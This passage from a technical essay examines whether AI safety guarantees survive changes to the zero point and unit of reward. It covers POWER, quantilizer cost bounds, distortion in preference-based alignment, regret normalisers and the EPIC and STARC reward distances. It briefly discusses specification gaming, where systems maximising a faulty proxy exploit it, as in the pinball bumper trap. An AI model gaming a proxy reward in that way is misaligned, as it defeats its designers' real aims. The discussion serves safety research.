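(1 − γ)/γ · [aV* + b/(1 − γ) − aR − b] = a · (1 − γ)/γ · (V* − R) + b.

POWER therefore changes to a·POWER + b, just as a reward R changes to aR + b. The shift cancels in the distance, so the distance is multiplied by a, as regret is. So optimality probability is invariant, while POWER and the distance are covariant.

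The claim that one state has more POWER than another keeps its meaning if we rescale and shift every reward function in the same way. The claim that a state has twice as much POWER as another loses its meaning, and a threshold such as "POWER below 0.6" needs a fixed range for the rewards.

The change must be the same for every reward function because POWER averages over them, and each could have its own unit. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. State A contributes 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while state B contributes 0 and 0.8, so their averages are 0.5 and 0.4. Doubling only the second reward function raises B's average to 0.8 and reverses the order, but it changes no optimal policy and so leaves optimality probability unchanged.

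The same classification helps explain some of Turner's other theorems, which bound how much these quantities can differ between two distributions of reward functions. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in POWER is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. Unlike probabilities, POWER depends on the unit of reward, so the bound has to fix the unit, which it does by restricting the range. With rewards between 0 and 100, the difference in POWER could be a hundred times as large.

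Turner gives an example with the largest possible difference in POWER. One distribution always produces a reward of 1 in every state and the other always produces 0, so POWER is 1 everywhere under the first and 0 everywhere under the second. Yet the two reward functions differ only by a constant, and an agent with either one is indifferent between all policies.

Another of Turner's bounds uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which rewards must change to turn one distribution into the other. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies both this distance and POWER by that constant, so the bound holds in any unit. No such bound is possible for optimality probability, because shrinking all rewards shrinks the Wasserstein distance towards zero without changing any optimality probability. In Turner's counterexample, one reward function gives a tiny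 reward in one state and the other gives it in a different state. The Wasserstein distance can be as small as we like, but the probability that staying in the first state is optimal is still 1 for one reward function and 0 for the other.

### What the test forbids

Stevens first applied the test to calculations. Hand points out that this is hard to define, since even an ordinary mean changes when inches become centimetres. In 1965 Adams, Fagot and Robinson applied the test instead to the statements people make using the results, which is also how Suppes understood it. Under this version, a company may calculate the 90% figure, but it must name a zero before concluding that its candidate is 90% as good as the best policy.

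Suppes and Zinnes defend the requirement by arguing that the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius is arbitrary, because the idea of a meteorological experiment that could tell the two scales apart is absurd. Likewise, no record of which gambles someone accepts could show that the candidate's return is 90 rather than 10, so a regulator who uses the 90% figure relies partly on the company's choice of zero.

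Critics reply that arithmetic works on numbers wherever they come from, and that statistical methods rely on assumptions about how data are distributed, not about scale types. Hand attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas of what measurement is. On the representational view, numbers stand for relations between things, and several sets of numbers can represent the same relations equally well. On the operational view, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, so each object has one correct number and there are no admissible changes to the numbers to test a claim against.

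Hand illustrates the difference between the representational and operational views with ten rocks, numbered from 1 to 10 according to which scratches which. Any new rock gets the number of the softest rock in the set that is harder than it. The average hardness of a pile of rocks is meaningless on the representational view, because the numbers represent only the order of hardness, but it is valid on the operational view. Other researchers can replicate the average using the same ten rocks, and can predict the averages of other piles.

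A published reward function can serve the same purpose as the ten rocks. Anyone with the function can check the claim "The candidate scores at least 90 on version 3 of this function", and the arbitrary zero does no harm as long as everyone uses the same one. But the claim is no evidence that a score of 90 is safe. Hand holds that operational measurements are useful when they yield good predictions, so on this view a developer needs evidence that the score predicts something people care about, such as accidents. If policies that score at least 90 rarely cause accidents, the threshold is as reasonable as the pass mark in a driving test. That evidence would not support keeping the same threshold after the rewards are shifted.

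Hand also reports an objection from Niederée, who thought that fixing a quantity by convention might suit bureaucrats but usually begs the scientific question. Hand answers that shared conventions are useful to other people too. This seems right for safety testing, where a common measure is clearly useful. But Hand also warns that using a proxy to control behaviour can distort the original aims, and cites educational league tables. Training systems to reach a given score could distort the aims of safety testing in the same way.

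*Measured Inference* sets two requirements for moving from a result on one scale to a claim that mentions no scale. The claim must be meaningful, and the scale must be permissible for the quantity in question. A guarantee can meet only the first requirement. For example, "The candidate closes 75% of the gap between present practice and the best" is invariant, but the true figure may differ if the reward function is only a proxy for what people want.

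The paper illustrates this with Loftus's 1978 criticism of memory experiments. If recall depends on memory strength in a nonlinear way, the group whose recall drops more isn't necessarily forgetting faster. The chance of recalling some letters could fall by 0.25 in one group and 0.08 in another while the underlying strength falls by 0.2 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Similarly, in the four-policy example, the proxy returns could be 100, 90, 60 and 0 while the returns under people's real preferences are 100, 50, 40 and 0. The order is the same, but under the real preferences the candidate closes only 10/60, or 17%, of the gap. Checking a guarantee for invariance can't detect this error, because the error doesn't come from the choice of units or zero point.

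*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, and proposes to draw it in terms of what researchers believe. One could similarly relax the test for safety claims by requiring a guarantee to hold for every zero that informed people find plausible, instead of every possible zero. Suppose everyone agrees that the right zero would lower the four original returns by at most 50. The candidate then reaches at least 80% of the best return, since the lowest possible figure is 40/50. "At least 80% of optimal" is still not invariant, but it holds for every zero in that range. Someone would still have to justify the limit of 50. Preferences between gambles provide no evidence about it, so the evidence has to come from the subject matter, for example from agreement about which outcome counts as no harm.

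## Ratio bounds: "90% of optimal" and "at most ten times the baseline's cost"

A ratio bound limits one quantity to a multiple of another, as in "at least 90% of the best return" or "at most ten times the baseline's cost". Such a bound survives rescaling, but a shift can break it or make it trivial, as happened to the 90% guarantee. Many ratio bounds are still correct theorems because their proofs assume something about where zero lies, but people can easily overlook that assumption when they reuse the result.

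### One problem with two approximation guarantees

Computer scientists call the two road-map tasks from the previous section minimum vertex cover and maximum independent set. The first is to choose the fewest junctions that together touch every road, and the second is to choose the most junctions with no road joining any two of them. The junctions outside a cover form an independent set, so making the cover one junction smaller makes the independent set one junction larger.

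A simple algorithm always finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest one. It picks roads one at a time, never two that share a junction, until it can pick no more. It then takes both ends of every road it picked. These junctions cover every road, because the algorithm could still have picked any road they missed. Every cover needs at least one end of each picked road, and no two picked roads share an end, so the smallest cover has at least half as many junctions as this one.

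Maximum independent set has no such guarantee. Ausiello and Paschos report that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a fraction n^(ε−1) of the largest set on a map with n junctions, for any ε above 0. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. For small ε, this fraction is barely more than 1/n, which choosing any single junction guarantees.

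Suppose a map has 100 junctions, the picked roads pair up all 100, and the smallest cover has 50. The algorithm returns every junction, and its ratio is exactly 2. Ausiello and Paschos note that almost all graphs, even fairly sparse ones, allow a perfect pairing of this kind, so choosing every junction, the worst possible solution, usually meets the factor-2 guarantee.

The differential ratio, which uses the worst value as a third quantity, removes the discrepancy:

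δ = (worst − value)/(worst − optimum).

The worst cover has 100 junctions and the worst independent set has none. The table scores four solutions on this map.

| Cover size | Multiple of smallest cover | Independent set left over | Share of largest independent set | Differential ratio, either task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 40 | 80% | 0.8 |
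| 50 | 1 | 50 | 100% | 1 |

Escoffier and Paschos (2004), in *Differential approximation of min sat, max sat and related problems*, give a short proof that the two scores always agree. An affine change of objective keeps the best solution best and the worst solution worst, and the constant and the multiplier then cancel as before. The multiplier here is −1, but the best and worst solutions still match because one task minimises and the other maximises.

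### What changes when the worst value is the zero

Vertex cover loses its constant guarantee under the differential ratio, because its score is now the same as independent set's. Other problems, such as graph colouring, look easier. The task there is to give neighbouring junctions different colours while using as few colours as possible. By the ordinary ratio this is one of the hardest problems to approximate, but Ausiello and Paschos report an algorithm with a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. The worst colouring gives each junction its own colour. On a map with 100 junctions that needs only 10 colours, the algorithm could use 27 and still meet its guarantee, since (100 − 27)/(100 − 10) is 0.81. If each colour is a radio frequency that must be paid for, the bill is then 2.7 times the minimum, despite the differential ratio of 0.81.

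Satisfiability problems show the opposite fault. Suppose a computer sets true/false switches to meet as many conditions as possible, and each condition involves three switches and fails for just one of their eight settings. Tossing a coin for every switch meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. Escoffier and Paschos cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an ordinary ratio better than this 7/8. Even the worst setting of all the switches may meet nearly 7/8 of the conditions, and the differential ratio doesn't count those. Escoffier and Paschos prove a differential guarantee of 8/(m + 8) for m conditions, which is about 7% when m is 100.

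For a maximisation task with a positive optimum, the two ratios differ by a term that depends on the zero. Rearranging the definition of δ gives value = δ·optimum + (1 − δ)·worst, so

value/optimum = δ + (1 − δ)·(worst/optimum).

For the candidate policy, δ is 0.9, and the formula reproduces the earlier percentages: 0.9 + 0.1 × 900/1,000 = 0.99 after the shift of +900, and 0.9 + 0.1 × (−80)/20 = 0.5 after the shift of −80. The shift changes only the second term. If the worst value is at least 0, the ordinary ratio is at least δ, so a differential guarantee also holds as an ordinary one. This doesn't follow when returns can be negative.

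The differential ratio requires knowing the worst value, which can be hard to find. For vertex cover, the worst value is the number of junctions. But if an independent set only counts when no other junction can be added to it, the worst solution is the smallest such set, and finding that is a well-known hard problem. The worst route for a travelling salesman is the longest tour, which is as hard to find as the shortest. The same is true in reinforcement learning, where the worst policy for a reward function is the best policy for its negative.

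A proof can sometimes bound δ without computing the worst value. Some researchers instead replace the worst value with an easily computed number below every solution's value. Ausiello and Paschos show that this can only raise the score. In the four-policy example, using −100 in place of the true worst return of 0 raises the candidate's score from 90% to 95% (190/200). A company that substitutes a very pessimistic figure because it can't find its worst policy will therefore make its candidate look better.

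### The quantilizer's cost bound

The best-known ratio bound on costs in AI safety concerns the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as an alternative to systems that maximise. A system that maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designers want, may choose actions that score well and do great harm. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

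A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution D over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 equally likely human actions, it picks one of the 100 that score highest. At q = 1 it imitates the human. As q shrinks towards 0, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the human might have taken.

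Suppose the proxy leaves out a cost c(a) for each action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes a. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

1. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base distribution and scales it up to a total probability of 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Multiply both sides by the cost: Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q. **This step needs c(a) ≥ 0**, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.
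3. Add up over all actions: E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. The bound is attractive because we don't have to know the cost function. We only have to believe that the trusted actions have a low average cost. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes and explicitly assumes that the unknown cost is never negative and that its average under the reference distribution is at most 1.

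Suppose 10% of the base distribution's actions cost 20 and the rest cost nothing, so the average cost is 2. If the proxy ranks the costly actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those, and its expected cost is 20, exactly the bound. The table shows the effect of adding the same constant to every cost.

| Change to every cost | Base cost | Ten times the base cost | Quantilizer's expected cost |
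|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| subtract 1 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| subtract 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| add 100 | 102 | 1,020 | 120 |

The quantilizer does the same thing in every row, but the bound is false in the two middle rows. After subtracting 2, it would even imply that the quantilizer costs nothing. In the last row the bound is true but nearly useless, since the cost can't exceed 120.

The repair is to measure costs from the lowest one. Let m be the least possible cost of any action the base distribution can produce. Then c(a) − m is never negative, and the three steps apply to it without further assumptions:

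E_Q[c] − m ≤ (E_D[c] − m)/q.

If the base distribution's average cost is above m, we can divide:

(E_Q[c] − m)/(E_D[c] − m) ≤ 1/q.

The repaired bound compares three quantities, which any invariant bound on sizes must do. In the table, m is 0, −1, −2 and 100, and the bound gives 20, 19, 18 and 120, all of which are correct.

### When no action has the least cost

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, had already proved an equivalent result in terms of reward. Carey splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden reward, and assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k under human demonstrations. If no action has a hidden reward above c, the quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least

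−k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

Hidden cost is the negative of hidden reward, so this is the repaired bound with m = −c. With q = 0.1 and k = 2, the guarantee is −20 if hidden rewards are never positive, but −65 if they can be as high as 5. Possible benefits weaken the guarantee because they can conceal harm in the demonstrations. If 90% of human actions have a hidden benefit of 5 and 10% have a hidden loss of 65, the average is only −2, but a quantilizer that selects the bad 10% loses 65.

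If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee fails. Suppose a human takes each of two actions half the time, and a system takes the first 60% of the time. If the first has a hidden reward of −X and the second +X, the human averages 0 and the system averages −0.2X, a loss that grows without limit as X grows. Carey proves that when hidden rewards are unlimited in both directions, the guarantee fails for every strategy except exact imitation. The repaired bound therefore survives changes of scale, but only if costs actually have a floor.

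If the estimate of the floor m is too low, the repaired bound still holds but is weaker. Each unit of error adds 9 to the permitted cost at q = 0.1 and 99 at q = 0.01. With the differential ratio, by contrast, a pessimistic guess about the worst value makes the candidate look better than it is.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true score subtracts a penalty for time spent doing this. The hidden reward in this game is never above 0, so the theorem applies. In the other two tasks, a car that must climb a hill and a one-legged hopping robot, the hidden reward has no such limit. The quantilizers beat the systems that maximised the proxy in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the pinball and car tasks, but the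 one with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation in the hopping task. The theorem was therefore a poor guide to where quantilizing would help. This isn't very surprising, because the theorem only limits how bad things can get, and the trained systems merely approximated a quantilizer, using a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/q compounds. If a system quantilizes separately at each of three steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A cost that depends on the whole sequence can then grow by the same factor.

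### Costs with a natural zero

Many costs, however, have a natural zero. The number of injuries, the number of patient records leaked and the time a pinball spends trapped can't be negative. The original quantilizer bound is sound for costs of this kind.

This reply is correct, but a natural zero does not always give a useful bound. Suppose a system dispatches ambulances, and 100 of the 102 deaths a year under human dispatchers are unavoidable. The count of deaths has a natural zero, and the bound for q = 0.1 allows 1,020 deaths, as in the last row of the table. Measuring from the 100 unavoidable deaths lowers the bound to 120. Finding the least possible cost is therefore useful even when zero is meaningful.

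The reply also applies only when harm is measured as a count, such as the number of injuries. Once a designer combines injuries with delays, expense and benefits into a single figure for overall value, zero injuries no longer means a total of zero. The designer could instead set zero at the value of doing nothing or of shutting the system down.

The value of doing nothing and the value of a shutdown are both hard to determine. Doing nothing is harmless for a chess program and disastrous for a car on a motorway. The value of a shutdown depends on when it happens and who takes over. A program may record a reward of 0 after shutdown, but that number is a software convention, and Martin and colleagues showed how much an agent's behaviour can depend on it.

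The proof of the original quantilizer bound requires zero to be the lowest possible cost, so clearly defining inaction and setting its cost to zero is not enough. If some actions are better than doing nothing, their costs relative to inaction are negative, and step 2 fails. This is likely for any system worth building, because people build systems to improve on doing nothing. Inaction can be the zero point only if cost measures a narrower kind of harm, one that no action can reduce below its level under inaction.

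A guarantee about the share of the optimum has weaker requirements. "At least 90% of the way from shutdown to the best policy" is invariant as long as the best policy is better than shutdown, and a policy worse than shutdown just gets a negative score. So shutdown can be a reasonable zero for a guarantee about benefits even if it is the wrong one for a bound on costs.

### Distortion in preference-based alignment

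Recent work applies ratio bounds to training language models on people's comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility is lost when users disagree and each may supply only one comparison. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations of users. The best possible distortion is 1.

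Each user in the model chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula with utilities between 0 and 1. If users prefer a worthless response to an ideal one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The best possible guarantee is then a distortion of about 2.34, which means at least 43% of the best average utility. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by choosing a distribution over responses that no permitted alternative beats in head-to-head comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

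Does the guarantee depend on where zero is? The comparisons can't supply one, because Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences in utility. Gölz and colleagues rest their proof on the inequality

P(x chosen over y) − ½ ≤ β[L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)],

where L = ¼ is the slope of the choice curve at its centre, and ℓ is the smaller slope of a straight line from the centre to the point where the utilities differ by 1. Suppose x is the better response. Since the curve flattens out, the left side is at most β[L·u(x) − L·u(y)]. The proof then replaces the second L with ℓ, and this is allowed only if u(y) is not negative. When y is the better response, the corresponding step needs u(x) not to be negative.

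The learned policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. If W is the learned policy's average utility and W* is the best policy's, this implies 0 ≤ L·W − ℓ·W*, so W*/W ≤ L/ℓ, which is the bound of 2.34. The coefficients L and −ℓ don't add up to zero, so a shift can break the bound. If W* is 0.7 and W is 0.3, the ratio is 2.33. Subtracting 0.2 from every utility raises it to 5, and adding 1 instead lowers it to 1.31. Neither shift changes the probabilities of any user's choices.

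So the distortion ratio relies on a zero. Gölz and colleagues state this assumption and point out that it is weaker than the normalisations used in earlier work on voting to avoid trivially infinite bounds. It is still an assumption about people's utilities, and it fails if zero is the utility of giving no answer, which is the natural choice, because harmful responses are worse than no answer and would have negative utility. The zero has to be at the end of the scale, as with the quantilizer.

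The choice of zero also affects how bad the worst case looks. In the construction behind the lower bound, a small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the majority gives the special response 0 and all the others a tiny utility. The group sizes are chosen so that every response wins half its comparisons, so no method can tell which one is special. If the tiny utility is 0.01 and β is 4.6, the minority makes up about 2.3% of users, and the average utility is 0.0229 for the special response and 0.0098 for each of the others. The special response's average is 2.34 times as high, but the difference is about 1.3% of the scale. Whether this is a serious loss depends on whether a utility of 0 really means worthless.

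Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep the same ratio for their main result, but they also prove a bound that needs no outside zero. They apply the inequality to each user's shortfall, the utility of that user's favourite response minus the utility of the response received. Shortfalls are never negative, whatever the zero. Let M be the average utility if everyone received their favourite. Leaving out sampling error, the bound is

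W ≥ W* − (L/ℓ − 1)(M − W*).

Adding a constant to the utilities moves W, W* and M together, so the bound stays correct, even if each user has a different constant. Where M is above W*, we can rearrange it as

(M − W)/(M − W*) ≤ L/ℓ,

which has the same form as the repaired quantilizer bound, with shortfall as the cost. If M is 0.9 and W* is 0.8, the learned policy achieves at least about 0.67. If everyone in a group shares a favourite response and the policy may always give it, M equals W* and the loss is zero apart from sampling error. In the minority example, the shortfall bound permits exactly the loss that occurs, so nothing is lost there by removing the dependence on zero.

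In their experiments, Brodkey and colleagues return to the ordinary ratio, with rescaled ratings as utilities. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and learned a policy that can serve different coffees to different groups. Its distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Shifting the ratings can change which group counts as worst served, though not which of two policies does better within a group. Suppose one group gets 0.15 out of a possible 0.20 and another gets 0.65 out of 0.80. The first group is worse served, with a distortion of 1.33 against 1.23. If the same ratings ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the distortions would be 1.04 and 1.09, and the second group would be worse served.

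## Regret bounds and what to divide them by

Shifting the reward function doesn't change regret, though it can change a ratio of two returns. Rescaling the reward function multiplies regret by the same factor, so "regret of at most ε" is meaningful only if the reward's range is stated or the regret is divided by another quantity in the same unit. Several quantities could serve as this normaliser, and they lead to different guarantees.

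### Rewards between 0 and 1

Theorists usually fix the unit by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Every return then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the rewards in the four-policy example lie between 0 and 10. Dividing them by 10 gives returns of 10, 9, 6 and 0, so the candidate's regret is 1, a tenth of the largest possible. To judge a regret, a reader needs to know the discount as well as the reward range, because at γ = 0.99 the largest possible regret is 100 and a regret of 1 is only a hundredth of it.

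A small regret under this convention can still be a large loss. For example, rewards might vary between 0 and 1 mostly because of luck, so that every policy has a return between 4.9 and 5.1. The worst policy then has a regret of 0.2, so every policy meets a regret limit of 0.2.

Under this convention, the regret figure also depends on which version of the reward the designer wrote down. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.9, and the designer adds potential shaping with a potential of 0 in some states and 10 in others. The shaping terms run from −10 to 9, so the new rewards can run from −10 to 10. To bring them back between 0 and 1, the designer has to add 10 and divide by 20, which turns a regret of 1 into 0.05. Both versions fit the convention and describe the same task.

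### When nobody knows the range

A system that learns as it goes may not know the range of its rewards in advance. In one standard model, an algorithm assigns probabilities to N actions in each of n rounds, then sees the reward each action would have earned. Its regret is the total reward of the best single action minus its own total. If all rewards lie between −M and M, well-known algorithms keep regret to around M√(n ln N).

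Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, argue that bounds of this kind should survive a change of units, just as a temperature forecast should be equally good in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They regard bounds that survive both shifts and rescaling as more "fundamental" than others. Many of the sharper bounds do not survive a shift. One has a main term of order √(M·|X*|·ln N), where X* is the best action's total payoff. Suppose there are ten actions with payoffs between 0 and 1 over 10,000 rounds, and the best action's total is 9,900. The formula gives about 151, ignoring constants. Subtracting 1 from every payoff turns gains into losses and changes X* to −100, so the formula gives about 15. The regret of any sequence of choices is the same in both versions, so an engineer who wants the better bound has to guess in advance whether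 to count gains or losses.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues remove the need to guess. In one of their bounds, |X*|·(M − |X*|/n) replaces M·|X*|, and this comes to 99 in both versions of the example. Another bound uses E_t, the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in round t, and E, the largest of these gaps:

regret ≤ 2√(ln N · (E₁² + … + E_n²)) + 4E ln N + 6E.

Adding a constant to every payoff in a round leaves the gaps between them unchanged, even if the constant differs from round to round. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number multiplies both the regret and its bound by that number, provided the bound's smaller terms scale the same way. A term such as M ln(Mn) does not, because doubling the payoffs more than doubles it. An algorithm that requires the payoff range in advance also depends on the reward scale, since the range is in reward units.

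Learning is harder when the algorithm sees only the payoff of the action it chose, as in a clinical trial where doctors see how each patient responds only to the treatment given. Researchers call this a bandit problem. If the range of payoffs is known, a single algorithm can guarantee that its regret over T rounds grows like √T in the worst case over all problems with that range, and like ln T on any fixed problem. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14.

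Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, prove that an algorithm that doesn't know the range of payoffs faces a tradeoff between its worst-case regret and its regret on fixed problems. They call a worst-case regret bound scale-free if it has the form (M − m)·Φ(T), where m and M are the lowest and highest possible payoffs and the algorithm knows neither. Any algorithm with such a bound must have regret that grows at least as fast as T/Φ(T) on every fixed problem where some action is worse than the best. If Φ(T) grows as √T, regret on these problems must therefore also grow at least as fast as √T.

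The proof relies on rare jackpots. Suppose one action pays 1 less than the best on average. In an alternative problem, the same action also pays an extra 2,000 or so about once in every thousand tries, which makes it the best by 1. An algorithm given the highest possible payoff can rule this out, which restores the ln T rate. Without that bound, it has to keep trying the inferior action in case there is a jackpot it hasn't seen. Giving it the lowest possible payoff doesn't help, probably because the algorithm soon discovers rare disasters among the actions it uses often, but can easily miss jackpots from actions that look bad, since it rarely tries them. In a safety-critical setting, rare disasters are still a problem because the algorithm has to cause them to discover them.

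Hadiji and Stoltz also give an algorithm that achieves the best possible trade-off and makes the same choices after any positive rescaling or shift of the payoffs. With ten actions, its worst-case bound is about 36% of the range per round after 10,000 rounds and 3.4% after a million. In simulations, they multiplied the payoffs of one problem by factors from 0.01 to 10, and the algorithm's rescaled regret stayed the same. UCB, a common algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, did much worse when the bonus was on the wrong scale. It chose almost at random when the bonus was far too large, and when the bonus was a hundred times too small, it explored too little and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

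### The best return minus the worst

A normaliser should at least change with the reward in the same way that regret does. The difference between the best and worst returns does so under every admissible change, which is why it is the most common choice. In the four-policy example this difference is 100, so the candidate's normalised regret is 10%. This means the candidate is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the worst policy and a 90% chance of the best.

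Now suppose engineers give the system a new action, which makes possible a fifth policy with a return of −900. The other four policies do not change.

| Policy | Regret | Divided by best minus worst, before | Divided by best minus worst, after | Divided by best minus present practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate | 10 | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| Present practice | 40 | 40% | 4% | 100% |
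| Former worst | 100 | 100% | 10% | 250% |
| New policy | 1,000 | – | 100% | 2,500% |

A rule that allows a normalised regret of 10% used to admit only the best policy and the candidate. With the new worst policy included, it also admits present practice and the former worst policy. Rescaling or shifting the reward doesn't change normalised regret, but normalised regret does depend on how badly the worst policy would perform, even if nobody would ever run that policy.

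A safety rule that compares losses with what is at stake becomes more permissive as the system becomes more dangerous, which is the opposite of what most people want from it. For example, a robot that can start fires would be allowed larger errors in everything else it does. One could defend the rule on the grounds that a loss of 10 is small compared with a possible catastrophe.

Dividing by the best return minus that of present practice avoids the problem, since the candidate policy affects neither. But this normaliser can be very small. If present practice had a return of 99, the normaliser would be 1 and the candidate's regret of 10 would come to 1,000%. If present practice were already the best policy, the normaliser would be zero and the ratio undefined. The large percentage helps in deciding whether to replace present practice, but it gives little information about how much harm the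 candidate would do.

### Bounding regret by the distance between two rewards

When a system is trained on a proxy because the true reward isn't available, researchers want to bound the regret using the similarity between the two reward functions. Comparing them transition by transition doesn't work, because two functions can assign very different values and still rank all policies the same way. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking.

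Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where S, A and S' are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random and independently. This makes any two rewards that differ only by potential shaping identical. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over random transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores units, so the distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and it reaches 1 if they are exactly opposed.

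Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on the true regret of a policy that is optimal for the other reward, and this bound tends to zero with the EPIC distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, extended it to any pair of policies. Write R₁ for the true reward and R₂ for the proxy, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. If the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · L₂(R₁) · D(R₁, R₂),

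where D is the EPIC distance, U is a constant, and L₂(R₁) is the square root of the sum of all squared rewards. The normaliser here is the size of the reward function, and that size isn't invariant. Shaping the true reward with a large potential can make L₂(R₁) a thousand times as large while the regret and the EPIC distance stay the same. The bound is still true, but a thousand times weaker.

Measuring the size after EPIC's adjustment would solve the problem with shaping. It would not solve a similar problem with successor redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing an action's expected reward. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and a reward N pays +1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B. No policy can gain from N. Let S be another reward, one that policies can gain from, and suppose that after EPIC's adjustment S and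 N are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Compare the rewards

R₁ = N + 0.01·S and R₂ = N − 0.01·S.

R₁ and R₂ have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01. Yet they rank all policies in opposite orders, so the best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁ and has a normalised regret (regret divided by the best return minus the worst) of 100%. Making the factor 0.01 smaller brings the distance as close to zero as we like. Skalse and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that, in every environment, EPIC gives no bound on normalised regret.

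EPIC treats N as a real difference because it is designed not to depend on the environment's transition probabilities, and N becomes a real incentive if A becomes more likely than B. The constant U in EPIC's bound therefore works for all transition probabilities. But EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that order policies identically whatever the transition probabilities are. Suppose two rewards are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, the first reward is 1 if the agent stays in the state and 0.1 if it moves to a certain other state, and the second reward swaps these values. In any given environment, both order policies by how often they take that action, yet their EPIC distance is above zero.

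A later distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses the transition probabilities, but its designers did not prove a regret bound for it. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In their example, an agent moves around a cycle of three states whatever it does, and both reward functions are zero for every move it can make. DARD is still positive, because the reward functions differ on impossible moves.

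### The STARC distances and their bounds

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, define a family of distances that remove all the changes that preserve the order of policies. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance has three ingredients:

- A linear function c that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. The result c(R) must itself differ from R only in those ways.
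- A norm n, which measures the size of c(R). Dividing by it gives the standardised reward s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), or zero if c(R) is zero.
- A metric m, equivalent to a norm up to constant factors, which measures the distance between the standardised rewards: d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

One suitable c needs only a fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random. It replaces the reward with the expected value of

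R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S'),

where V is the expected return of π from a given state and S' is the random next state. The V terms are a form of potential shaping, and taking the expected value removes any redistribution. The best return minus the worst is a valid choice for n.

Every STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike, and it gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

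J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

And for any two rewards there are policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) for which

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The constants U and L are positive and depend on the environment and the distance chosen, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case normalised regret, and any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. Rescaling or shaping either reward leaves d and the normalised regret unchanged, so both inequalities are invariant.

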